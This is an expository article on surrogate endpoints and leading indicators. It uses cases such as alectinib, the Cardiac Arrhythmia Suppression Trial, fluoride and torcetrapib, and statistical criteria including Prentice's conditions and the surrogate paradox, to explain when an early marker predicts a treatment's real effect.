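# Surrogate endpoints and leading indicators: judging decisions before their outcomes are known

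## What surrogate endpoints are and why they are used

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the result they want to know, usually because that result would take too long to arrive. People outside medicine do the same thing under other names. A school system judges a reading scheme by test scores, and an investor judges a fund by what its holdings seem to be worth this quarter.

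The lung cancer drug alectinib is a typical case. In December 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for ALK-positive lung cancer, a form driven by a rearranged gene. The approval covered patients whose cancer had grown despite an older drug, crizotinib, or who could not tolerate that drug. The agency relied on the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, usually at least 30% in diameter. According to FDA's *Alectinib approved for (ALK) positive metastatic non-small cell lung cancer (NSCLC)* (2017), 38% of 87 patients responded in one trial and 44% of 138 in another.

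That evidence came quickly. *Time To Response In Patients With Advanced Anaplastic Lymphoma Kinase (ALK)-Positive Non-Small-Cell* (Gadgeel, Shaw and colleagues, 2019), an analysis funded by Roche, the drug's maker, reported a median time to response of 6 weeks in the smaller trial and 8 weeks in the larger. The first scans were done at those times, so some tumours may have shrunk sooner.

Evidence on survival took far longer to arrive. Because FDA had acted on response rates, Roche had to run a further study to confirm that patients benefited, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's notice *FDA Approves New Targeted Therapeutic for Lung Cancer* (2015). One such study, ALEX, randomly assigned 303 patients to alectinib or crizotinib. By November 2017 the results showed that patients on alectinib got worse or died at 0.53 times the rate of the others, and FDA turned its provisional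 approval into a regular one. *Alectinib versus crizotinib in previously untreated ALK-positive advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (October 2025) reported the final survival analysis. Median survival was 81.1 months on alectinib and 54.2 on crizotinib. The death rate on alectinib was 0.78 times that on crizotinib, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.08, so the data do not rule out that the two drugs are equal on survival. These results, published ten years after the first approval, also come from a different group of patients. The ALEX patients had taken no earlier drug for their advanced cancer, whereas the 2015 approval was for people who had already tried crizotinib.

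### The terms

The *final outcome* is the result that people want from a decision, such as longer life, higher lifetime earnings or cash returned to investors. A *marker* is any intermediate measure available before the final outcome. In the alectinib decisions, the markers were the response rate and *progression-free survival* (the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies), and the final outcome was *overall survival* (the time until death).

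A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker used in clinical trials as a substitute for measuring how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the US government's glossary, sorts surrogate endpoints by strength of evidence. A *candidate* is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data, and it can support accelerated approval, the provisional US route used for alectinib in 2015. A *validated* surrogate has strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit, and it can support approval without a further study. The glossary also covers early measures that patients care about for their own sake, such as how much exercise a person with heart failure can tolerate. These measures have some value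 even if they predict survival poorly.

In economics and business, the usual term is *leading indicator*, meaning a marker that tends to change before the outcome does. For example, building permits tend to fall before construction does.

The *treatment effect* is the difference between what happens after a decision and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so a randomised trial compares two groups and lets chance decide who receives the treatment. The groups are then alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, and any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. The two alectinib trials behind the 2015 approval had no comparison group. That is acceptable for measuring response rates, because lung tumours seldom shrink by a third on their own, but not for measuring an effect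 on survival, because nobody can say how long those patients would have lived without the drug.

### Correlation across people and effects of a treatment

Suppose someone wants to lose body fat and tracks their progress by weighing themselves. Heavier people mostly have more fat, so weight is a good marker of fat across people. But an hour in a sauna can take off a kilogram of water without reducing fat, and a few months of lifting weights can replace fat with muscle without changing weight. The correlation across people therefore doesn't establish that a change in weight will show how the sauna or the training affected fat.

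The same thing can happen in a trial even when patients whose tumours shrink clearly outlive the rest on both drugs. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients on an old drug see their tumours shrink and live 24 months on average, while the other 80 live 12 months, so the group averages 14.4 months. A new drug shrinks tumours in 40 of 100 similar patients. These are the 20 who would have responded anyway and another 20 whose tumours shrink for a while but who live no longer than they would have on the old drug. The 40 responders average 18 months and the other 60 average 12, so the whole group still averages 14.4 months, even though the new drug doubled the response rate.

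Comparing responders with non-responders is misleading because it groups people by something that happened after treatment began, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Responders may have had a slower-moving disease or better general health to begin with. They also had to survive until the first scan to be counted as responders.

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses a review by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Patients who respond to these drugs live longer than those who don't. Across the trials, though, the correlation between a drug's effect on response and its effect on survival was only 0.57. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, differences in the response effect account for about a third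 of the variation in the survival effect. The confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.89, so response could be anything from a nearly useless marker to a good one. For progression-free survival, the correlation was 0.42. Statisticians call this correlation across trials the *trial-level association*, and it matters far more to someone deciding on a new drug than the correlation across patients.

DeMets and colleagues accordingly set two requirements for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the final outcome, and the treatment's effect on it must capture the treatment's whole net effect on that outcome. The second requirement is harder to meet. Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) had already proposed a strict criterion, that a statistical test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Tumour response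 in the invented example fails this criterion, because a trial that tested response would find a benefit even though the treatment does not improve survival.

### Medicine, policy and investment

In medicine the best-established marker is probably blood pressure. Many trials, with many different drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure reduces the risk of stroke, and FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives it as the example of a measure that can stand in for the clinical event. FDA based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate endpoint. Cancer medicine relies more on surrogate endpoints. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) examined 188 uses of cancer drugs that FDA approved from 2006 to 2017. Response rate was the basis for 38% of them, progression-free survival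 for 34%, and survival or patients' own reports for the remaining 28%. FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogate endpoints that it has accepted or would accept, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* the table omits the strength of the evidence for each, and reviews suggest that many supposedly validated ones lack enough evidence. FDA also warns that a marker validated in one setting can mislead in another, usually because the treatment has effects that the marker does not capture.

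The outcomes of social policy can take decades to appear. A government may fund preschool for four-year-olds in the hope that they will earn more as adults. Evaluators therefore look at earlier measures, such as test scores at the end of the year or, for a job training course, earnings in the first year or two. Both can mislead. A teacher can raise scores by rehearsing the test with students. People on a training course are often not working while they attend, so their early earnings can fall below those of people who never enrolled, even if the course raises their earnings later. Some economists combine several early markers into a single forecast of the long-run result, called a surrogate index, so that the forecast depends less on any one marker.

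A private equity fund buys companies that are not listed on a stock exchange and pays its investors as it sells them, commonly over ten years or more. In the meantime, investors see an interim valuation, which the fund's own manager usually estimates. The manager therefore supplies the marker used to judge the manager's own performance, whereas an independent committee read the scans for alectinib.

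Investors and central banks also follow indices built from leading indicators such as building permits and factory orders, but these serve a different purpose from the markers above. A forecaster who only wants to know whether a recession is coming can rely on a correlation alone, for as long as it lasts. A government that tried to raise output by telling its officials to issue more permits would only raise the indicator.

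### Why people use markers

The obvious reason to use surrogate endpoints is to save time, although the saving can be smaller than expected. In the trials Chen and colleagues collected, those measuring response rate took a median of 25 months, compared with 31 for progression-free survival and 33 for survival. The researchers could not distinguish the last two figures. But the response-rate trials were slowed by enrolling only about 9 patients a month, compared with 32 for the survival trials. After adjusting for enrolment speed and the number of treatments patients had already had, Chen and colleagues estimated that using response rate saved 19 months and progression-free survival saved 11, from a starting point of about 46 months. They saw no clear saving among patients on their third or later treatment, though only three survival trials fell in that group. Very sick patients die soon,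 so trials can measure their survival almost as early as the surrogate.

Some final outcomes are also rare, so trials that measure them need many patients. Suppose a blood pressure drug cuts the share of patients who have a stroke each year from 1% to 0.75%. By the standard formula, a one-year trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 22,000 patients in each group. Following everyone for four years reduces that to a little over 5,000. Suppose the drug also lowers systolic pressure by 5 points, and pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15. A trial that measures blood pressure then needs about 140 patients per group, because every patient has a blood pressure to measure, whereas few have a stroke.

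Then there is cost, which mostly means the number of patients. The trials that measured survival in the data of Chen and colleagues had a median of 676 patients, and those that measured response had 136. DeMets and colleagues explain why: many things besides the treatment influence how long and how well people live, so the treatment's share of the difference is small and takes a larger trial to detect. ALEX is a good illustration. A standard approximation for the number of events (deaths, say) that a trial with two equal groups must record is

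$$d = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln \mathrm{HR})^2}$$

where HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events in one group divided by the rate in the other, and the two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the effect on progression-free survival, 0.53, the formula gives about 80 events. For the effect on survival, 0.78, it gives about 510 deaths, and ALEX enrolled 303 people. The trial could not have settled the survival question at that effect size even if every patient had died, which fits the remark of Mauro (2025), reporting for the patient magazine *Cure*, that the investigators had not designed it to.

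Surrogates are also used because a trial of the clinical outcome would sometimes be unethical, as FDA notes, and because waiting for clinical outcomes discourages investment. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that each year cut from the time to market raises spending on research and development by 7 to 23%. IFP adds that poorly validated markers divert resources to drugs that do not work, so the gain depends on using a good marker. Opinions differ on how often markers are good. DeMets, in the lecture slides *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, advises researchers to rely on surrogates as little as possible.

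### What an auditor has to find out

Anyone who must rely on a marker, or check someone else's reliance on one, has to answer four questions. They are in this order because you can start on the first knowing only the mechanism, while the last can take a decade to answer.

1. *Is the marker on the causal route from the decision to the final outcome?* Tumour size plausibly is, since growing tumours are what kills most patients with advanced lung cancer. But a response rate leaves out harm done by other routes, and 28% of the patients who took alectinib in ALEX had serious adverse reactions.

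2. *Do effects on the marker predict effects on the final outcome?* Answering this takes a set of finished trials that measured both. The trials also have to resemble the new case. DeMets and colleagues argue that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class, so the 0.57 for checkpoint inhibitors is weak evidence about alectinib in either direction.

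3. *What happens if the marker is wrong?* The people who could take alectinib in 2015 had already tried crizotinib and had a fatal disease. Compare the drugs that doctors once gave to hundreds of thousands of people a year to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, until a placebo-controlled trial showed that they tripled the death rate.

4. *Who checks later, and what must they do if the result disappoints?* Roche had a legal duty to run a confirming study. A school district that buys a reading scheme on the strength of one year's test scores usually has no such duty, and by the time its pupils are earning, the people who chose the scheme will mostly have left.

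## Choosing a marker by its causal link to the outcome

Two biostatisticians, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), drew four diagrams of how a treatment's effect on a marker can differ from its effect on the patient. Their paper has no formula, but one line of algebra helps to keep the diagrams apart:

$$\text{effect on the outcome} = a \times b + c$$

Here *a* is the treatment's effect on the marker, *b* is the change in the outcome caused by a one-unit change in the marker, and *c* is the treatment's effect on the outcome through other routes. A trial that measures only the marker estimates *a*. Anyone relying on the marker has to take *b* from another source, often a comparison of people with high and low readings, and assume that *c* is close to zero.

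### Four ways a marker fails

The marker may lie off the causal path of the disease, in which case *b* is zero however strong the correlation. For example, pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have many CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The drug interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but in a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming said that giving it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the CD4 count plays no part in how the virus reaches the child. Presumably the amount of virus affects both the CD4 count and the risk of transmission. He gave no trial figures, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. Such markers are still useful for diagnosis and prognosis, where a correlation is enough.

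A disease can also harm people by several paths when the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the marker. The usual mistake is then to overestimate *b*. Fleming's example is a hypothetical drug that lowers LDL cholesterol as much as an established one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the established drug cut heart attacks by 30%, with 20 points coming from lower LDL and 10 from its effects on other blood fats. Anyone who credits the whole 30% to LDL will forecast the same reduction for the new drug, but if the new drug doesn't affect the other fats, the reduction will be 20%.

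Real failures are harder to match to a single diagram. In the Concorde trial, doctors gave 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms zidovudine either at once or only when symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre higher over three years. Yet 175 people in that group became ill or died, against 171 in the deferred group, and deaths alone were 95 against 76. Fleming and DeMets also looked at 16 large AIDS trials. CD4 counts improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 where it did not. Predictions based on CD4 counts would therefore have been right in 9 of the 16 trials. Fleming and DeMets could not say which diagram explained the mismatch. They labelled their table of causes speculation, and marked more than one cause as plausible for most of the failures in it.

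Sometimes the treatment works by a path that doesn't include the marker, so *a* is near zero while *c* is large and good. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers hoped that interferon-gamma would restore the killing, and they first planned a short trial that measured only that. Before it began, they redesigned the trial to run for a year and count serious infections. Interferon-gamma cut the rate of infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the short trial would have led them to reject a good drug. A marker can also make a good treatment look bad if it is measured too early. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, DeMets describes a trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes. Early on, patients under tight control tended to have more damaged vessels in the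 eye, but with longer follow-up they lost less sight.

Fleming and DeMets thought markers most often fail because the treatment has other, usually unexpected, effects that make *c* negative. Sodium fluoride makes bone denser, and doctors used it widely for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it. In a four-year trial of 202 women, it raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. The women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 on placebo, and 163 new spinal fractures, against 136. The researchers concluded that the drug had made the bones brittle.

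A kidney disease trial that Fleming described is more surprising, because the link between marker and outcome held within the trial. The patients had end-stage kidney disease, which leaves people with too few red blood cells. The trial compared a standard dose of a drug that stimulates red blood cell production with a higher dose. The marker was haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. In both groups, every 10-point increase in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so it should have cut the death rate by at least 25%. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher than with the standard dose. Fleming attributed the excess deaths mainly to other effects of the drug, probably including blood clots.

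### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with many of these beats died at about four times the rate of the others. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats very well, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would prevent sudden death. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious. FDA had approved encainide and flecainide only for severe rhythm disorders. But by April 1989, their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other (Maloney, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1989).

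A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and had found no major toxicity. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, adds that the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger. Some heart attack survivors die of arrhythmias even without the drugs, so a few deaths caused by a drug are hard to detect without a large placebo group.

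The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trial, known as CAST, which planned to enrol 4,400 patients. DeMets and Friedman describe its design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs during a run-in period. The investigators then randomly assigned those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. They designed a one-sided test, for benefit only, because proving harm was not their main aim. Before the first patient enrolled, the trial's safety monitoring board set a stricter standard for benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm.

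In September 1988 the board saw the first figures, which showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The groups were labelled only Drug X and Drug Y, and the board did not ask which was which. It decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number the trial expected, were too few to act on. The group with 19 deaths was taking the active drugs. A later search for unreported deaths changed the September figures to 10 and 22, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm, so the board's caution was defensible. By January the gap had widened, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

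The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The tripling that Fleming and others quote is this figure rounded up. After late reports came in, Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, put the final totals at 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. These totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, seven of them on the drugs, according to the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce, so the deaths were 56 and 25.

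Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had received it and its early results were slightly favourable. This time the investigators also gave half the patients a placebo during the run-in, which now lasted two weeks. In those two weeks, seventeen patients died suddenly on moricizine and three on placebo. In the original design every patient took an active drug during the run-in, so the investigators could not have seen this difference.

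Everyone who reached the main comparison had shown a large improvement in the marker during the run-in, so the harm cannot have come from patients whose extra beats got worse on entry. It must have come by a route that bypassed the marker, which is how Fleming classifies the case. Drugs that suppress one arrhythmia can provoke another, but the excess was not confined to arrhythmia. There were 17 deaths and arrests from other heart causes on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Nobody established the mechanism. It is also unclear whether suppressing the beats did these patients any good. According to the review of the interim results, arrhythmic deaths in the placebo group were as rare as among heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. People whose extra beats are easily suppressed by a drug may be at low risk to begin with, which would leave little risk for the drug to reduce.

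### Torcetrapib and HIV viral load

Cholesterol looked like a stronger marker than extra heartbeats, though early trials of lowering it were disappointing. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. The treatments cut cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. Results were better with statins. In a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%, and researchers began to find that effects on LDL cholesterol predicted effects on survival.

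Torcetrapib improved two markers. It raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and it lowered LDL cholesterol further when patients took it with the statin atorvastatin. The investigators stopped the main trial early because patients on the combination had more deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Fleming explains that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure through the hormones that regulate it. Measuring blood fats does not detect that effect. At the same meeting, Richard Kuntz asked whether a marker would be safe if many different kinds of treatment showed the same result. Fleming agreed that this would help, but said that blood fats had seemed to have that support until torcetrapib.

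Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a better surrogate. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets doubted it, because the new protease inhibitors cut viral load sharply but, on the evidence then available, only briefly. In his later talk, Fleming said it was "probably going to be a pretty reliable surrogate" for AIDS and death if the drug kept the virus undetectable for a year and the patients had CD4 counts below 150, which means advanced disease. He thought its use in newly infected people was a much more complicated question.

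Strength of correlation doesn't separate these cases, since blood fats also predict heart disease. Three other differences probably do. First, HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes the virus for good removes the disease's only cause, whereas heart disease has many causes and HDL may or may not be one of them. Second, the size and duration of the effect matter. Fleming requires a year without detectable virus, which is far more than a statistically significant drop. Third, people with advanced HIV face such a high risk from the virus that side effects would have to be very bad to cancel the gain. Someone newly infected may take the drugs for decades before the virus would have made them ill, so *c* could matter much more. The same marker can therefore be good enough for one group of patients and doubtful for another on the same drug.

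### The surrogate paradox

The failures so far came from getting *b* wrong or from ignoring *c*. A marker can still fail when *c* is zero for everyone and raising the marker never hurts anybody. For example, a treatment might move the marker from 0 to 1 in 70% of people, whose outcome is 0.5 on some scale of health whatever the marker's value. In the other 30%, it might move the marker from 1 to 0, and their outcome would fall with it.

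| Share of people | Marker without treatment | Marker with treatment | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The average marker rises by 0.4 and the average outcome falls by 0.3. Raising the marker by one unit helps 30% of people by a full point and does nothing for the rest, so the average value of *b* is 0.3. An analyst who multiplies the averages forecasts a gain of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. But the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together across people:

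$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = 0.12 - 0.42 = -0.30$$

The covariance is strongly negative because the treatment lowers the marker in exactly the people for whom the marker matters. Comparing patients would not reveal the problem, because people with a marker of 1 do half a point better than people with a marker of 0 in both the treated and untreated groups. The kidney patients showed this pattern too, although Fleming blamed a harmful side effect in that case.

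Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name surrogate paradox to cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the marker and the marker has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They showed that this can happen with markers that satisfy three established definitions of a good surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that VanderWeele (2013) proposed for judging whether a marker avoids the paradox. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the marker? Might the link between marker and outcome be due to confounding, meaning that something else drives both? Might the treatment change the marker in some people, while the outcome depends on the marker in others? If the answer to each is "probably not", the marker is safer, though that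 remains a judgement.

A stricter set of conditions compares the two groups in a trial. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes it from Parast and colleagues (2024), and the conditions rule out the paradox if all of them hold:

1. In each group, people with a higher marker tend to have a better outcome.
2. For any level of the marker, at least as large a share of the treated as of the untreated exceed it.
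3. Among people with the same marker reading, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

The proof is short. Write $S^1$ and $Y^1$ for marker and outcome with treatment, and $S^0$ and $Y^0$ for the same without it. Then

$$E[Y^1] \;\ge\; \sum_s E[Y^0 \mid S^0=s]\,P(S^1=s) \;\ge\; E[Y^0]$$

The middle term is the average outcome that the treated would have if each marker reading went with the same outcome for them as for the untreated. The left-hand inequality follows from condition 3, and the right-hand one from conditions 1 and 2. In the invented example, the three terms are 0.35, 0.85 and 0.65. The left-hand inequality fails because treated people with a marker of 1 have an outcome of 0.5, while untreated people with the same reading have an outcome of 1.

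Condition 3 is the hard one to check, because it needs outcomes from both groups, which don't yet exist for a new treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria that use only observable data, but those data must still include the outcome. Analysts therefore use results from trials of earlier treatments and assume that they apply to the new one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists recent work on how far that assumption can be violated before the surrogate paradox can occur.

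### A procedure for a new marker

The first step is to draw a causal diagram before looking at any results, with the decision on the left, the final outcome on the right, and every route by which the decision might affect the outcome, including harm, cost and lost time. The next step is to add the marker. If it is connected to the outcome only through a common cause, as the CD4 count is with transmission to a baby, it can be used to identify who is at risk but not to judge the treatment. If it lies on one of several routes, the analyst needs to find out whether the estimate of *b* came from people or treatments that also differed on the other routes.

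The next step is to list the effects that would bypass the marker. Fleming and DeMets warn that these are often unanticipated, so the list will be incomplete. Good starting points are the effects of similar treatments and the variation in the marker's response between people. A marker that rises by 0.4 on average but falls in 30% of people deserves a closer look. This variation can often be checked early, using readings taken before and during treatment.

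For each effect on the list, name the observation that would expose it, and decide who will make it and when.

| Decision and marker | Effect that bypasses the marker | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride, judged by bone density | The new bone is brittle | Fractures, including those outside the spine |
| Torcetrapib, judged by HDL cholesterol | Blood pressure rises | Blood pressure at every visit, then strokes |
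| Moricizine, judged by extra heartbeats | The drug causes sudden deaths in the first days | Deaths against a placebo group from the first dose |
| A reading scheme, judged by test scores | Teachers rehearse the test | A different test a year later |
| The same reading scheme | Reading takes hours from mathematics | Mathematics scores |

The blood pressure readings and the mathematics scores would be available as early as the marker, so there is little excuse for not measuring them. Fractures and deaths take longer to observe and require more people. If a serious effect would show up only in the final outcome, Fleming and DeMets would use the marker to decide whether a treatment deserves a large trial, and would use that trial to judge the treatment.

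## Testing whether a marker predicts the effect on the outcome

Showing that a marker is a good surrogate requires data on the final outcome, although a causal diagram can be enough to reject a poor one. In 1989 Prentice set out criteria for testing a surrogate within a single trial. They remain the clearest statement of the requirements, but few trials are large enough to show that a marker meets them. Most of the useful evidence comes from comparing treatment effects on the marker and on the outcome across many trials.

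### Prentice's criteria

Write $Z$ for the treatment group, $S$ for the marker and $T$ for the final outcome, and let $f(T \mid S)$ be the distribution of outcomes among people with a given marker reading. Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* states the criteria in terms of event rates over time. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, restate them as four conditions:

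1. The treatment changes the marker: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
2. The treatment changes the outcome: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
3. The marker predicts the outcome: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
4. Given the marker, the outcome is independent of the treatment: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The fourth condition does most of the work. It means that two patients with the same marker reading have the same prospects whichever treatment they took, so the treatment has no net effect by routes that bypass the marker (*c* in the previous section is zero). To see why this matters, split each treatment group by marker reading:

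$$f(T \mid Z) = \sum_s f(T \mid S=s, Z)\, f(S=s \mid Z) = \sum_s f(T \mid S=s)\, f(S=s \mid Z)$$

The first equality holds for any treatment, and the second follows from condition 4. Under that condition, a treatment that leaves the marker unchanged also leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, because the last factor is the same in both groups.

A treatment can change a marker without changing the outcome rate, even when the marker predicts the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients in each group and a marker with three levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the bad outcome. On the control treatment, 50 patients are at the first level, 300 at the second and 150 at the third. On the new treatment the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. The new treatment moves patients from the middle level to both of the others, and exactly 280 patients in each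 group have the bad outcome. A trial that measured only the marker would find a large effect, although the treatment has no overall effect on the outcome. Prentice assumed that such exact cancellation does not occur. He thought the assumption was usually harmless, but said that anyone relying on it has to justify it.

His example shows how hard condition 4 is to meet. Suppose researchers want to judge breast cancer screening by how many women are diagnosed with advanced cancer, instead of waiting for deaths. Screening must make no difference to the death rate among women without that diagnosis, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening must also make no difference to the death rate among women with the diagnosis, so the definition has to be narrow enough that finding such a tumour earlier no longer helps. A definition that meets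 one requirement tends to violate the other.

Prentice also argued that a surrogate's usefulness depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a useful surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, he wrote, but hardly for comparing cholesterol drugs. He ended "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, differences between the groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol had not produced the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

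### Why one trial rarely settles the matter

Condition 4 requires a difference to be zero, but a small trial can miss a real difference. Buyse and Molenberghs tested the criteria on a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart by one year, and the marker was losing at least two lines by six months. Interferon was harmful, multiplying the odds of the bad outcome by 1.93. Adjusting for the marker reduced this to 1.44, which was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.34), so on a literal reading the marker meets the condition. But an odds ratio of 1.44 would be a substantial remaining effect, and 190 patients are too few to distinguish it from no effect.

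Condition 2 creates a different problem. If the trial has already shown a clear effect on the final outcome, nobody needs a surrogate for that treatment. If it hasn't, the marker fails the test even if it is a good surrogate.

Adjusting for the marker also has the same problem as comparing responders with non-responders, because treated and untreated patients with the same reading may differ in other ways. The adjusted effect then combines the treatment's effects that bypass the marker with the effects of those differences.

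### The proportion of treatment effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, tried to replace the pass-or-fail test with an estimate. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

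Condition 4 implies that the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the marker equals 1. Freedman and colleagues proposed accepting a marker if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion was above some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

One trial followed 3,806 men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. Of the men on the drug cholestyramine, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. The drug's estimated effect on the log odds of these events was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol measured after one year halved it to −0.131. Cholesterol therefore seemed to explain half the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

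The interval is wide because the treatment effect is in the denominator, and this one was only about two standard errors from zero. Freedman and colleagues calculated how often a perfect marker, one that explains the whole treatment effect, would pass their test. With an effect two standard errors from zero, the test would show that the marker explains at least half the effect 39% of the time, even in their most favourable case. With four standard errors this rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the marker explains at least three quarters is still only 25%. Few trials have effects that clear, and a surrogate is less necessary in those that do.

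Even a precise estimate would be misleading, because the quantity isn't a proportion. In the notation of the previous section, a simple linear model gives

$$PE = \frac{ab}{ab + c}$$

Suppose a treatment produces a benefit of 0.20 through the marker, and a side effect reduces that benefit by 0.10. The net effect is 0.10, so the marker "explains" 200% of it. A reader who takes a high proportion as reassuring would be reassured by a harmful side effect. The proportion is negative if the side effect outweighs the benefit, and it can be almost any number if the two nearly cancel. In the two ovarian cancer trials described below, the estimated proportion for time to progression was 1.34.

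Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting two other quantities instead. One is the association between marker and outcome among patients on the same treatment, which was very strong in the eye trial, with an odds ratio of about 18.5. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the marker. In the eye trial it was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15. A single trial has many patients but only one treatment effect, so it can show that the marker predicts how individuals will do but provide almost no information about how an effect on the marker translates into an effect on the outcome.

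### Pooling many trials

With several trials there are several treatment effects to compare. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, model patient $j$ in trial $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment effect on the marker in trial $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the effect on the outcome. The model gives a separate measure for the association across patients and for the trial-level association. The *individual-level R-squared* is the squared correlation between the error terms $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$. It measures whether patients who do better than the rest of their group on the marker also do better on the outcome. The *trial-level R-squared* is the squared correlation between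 the effects themselves:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

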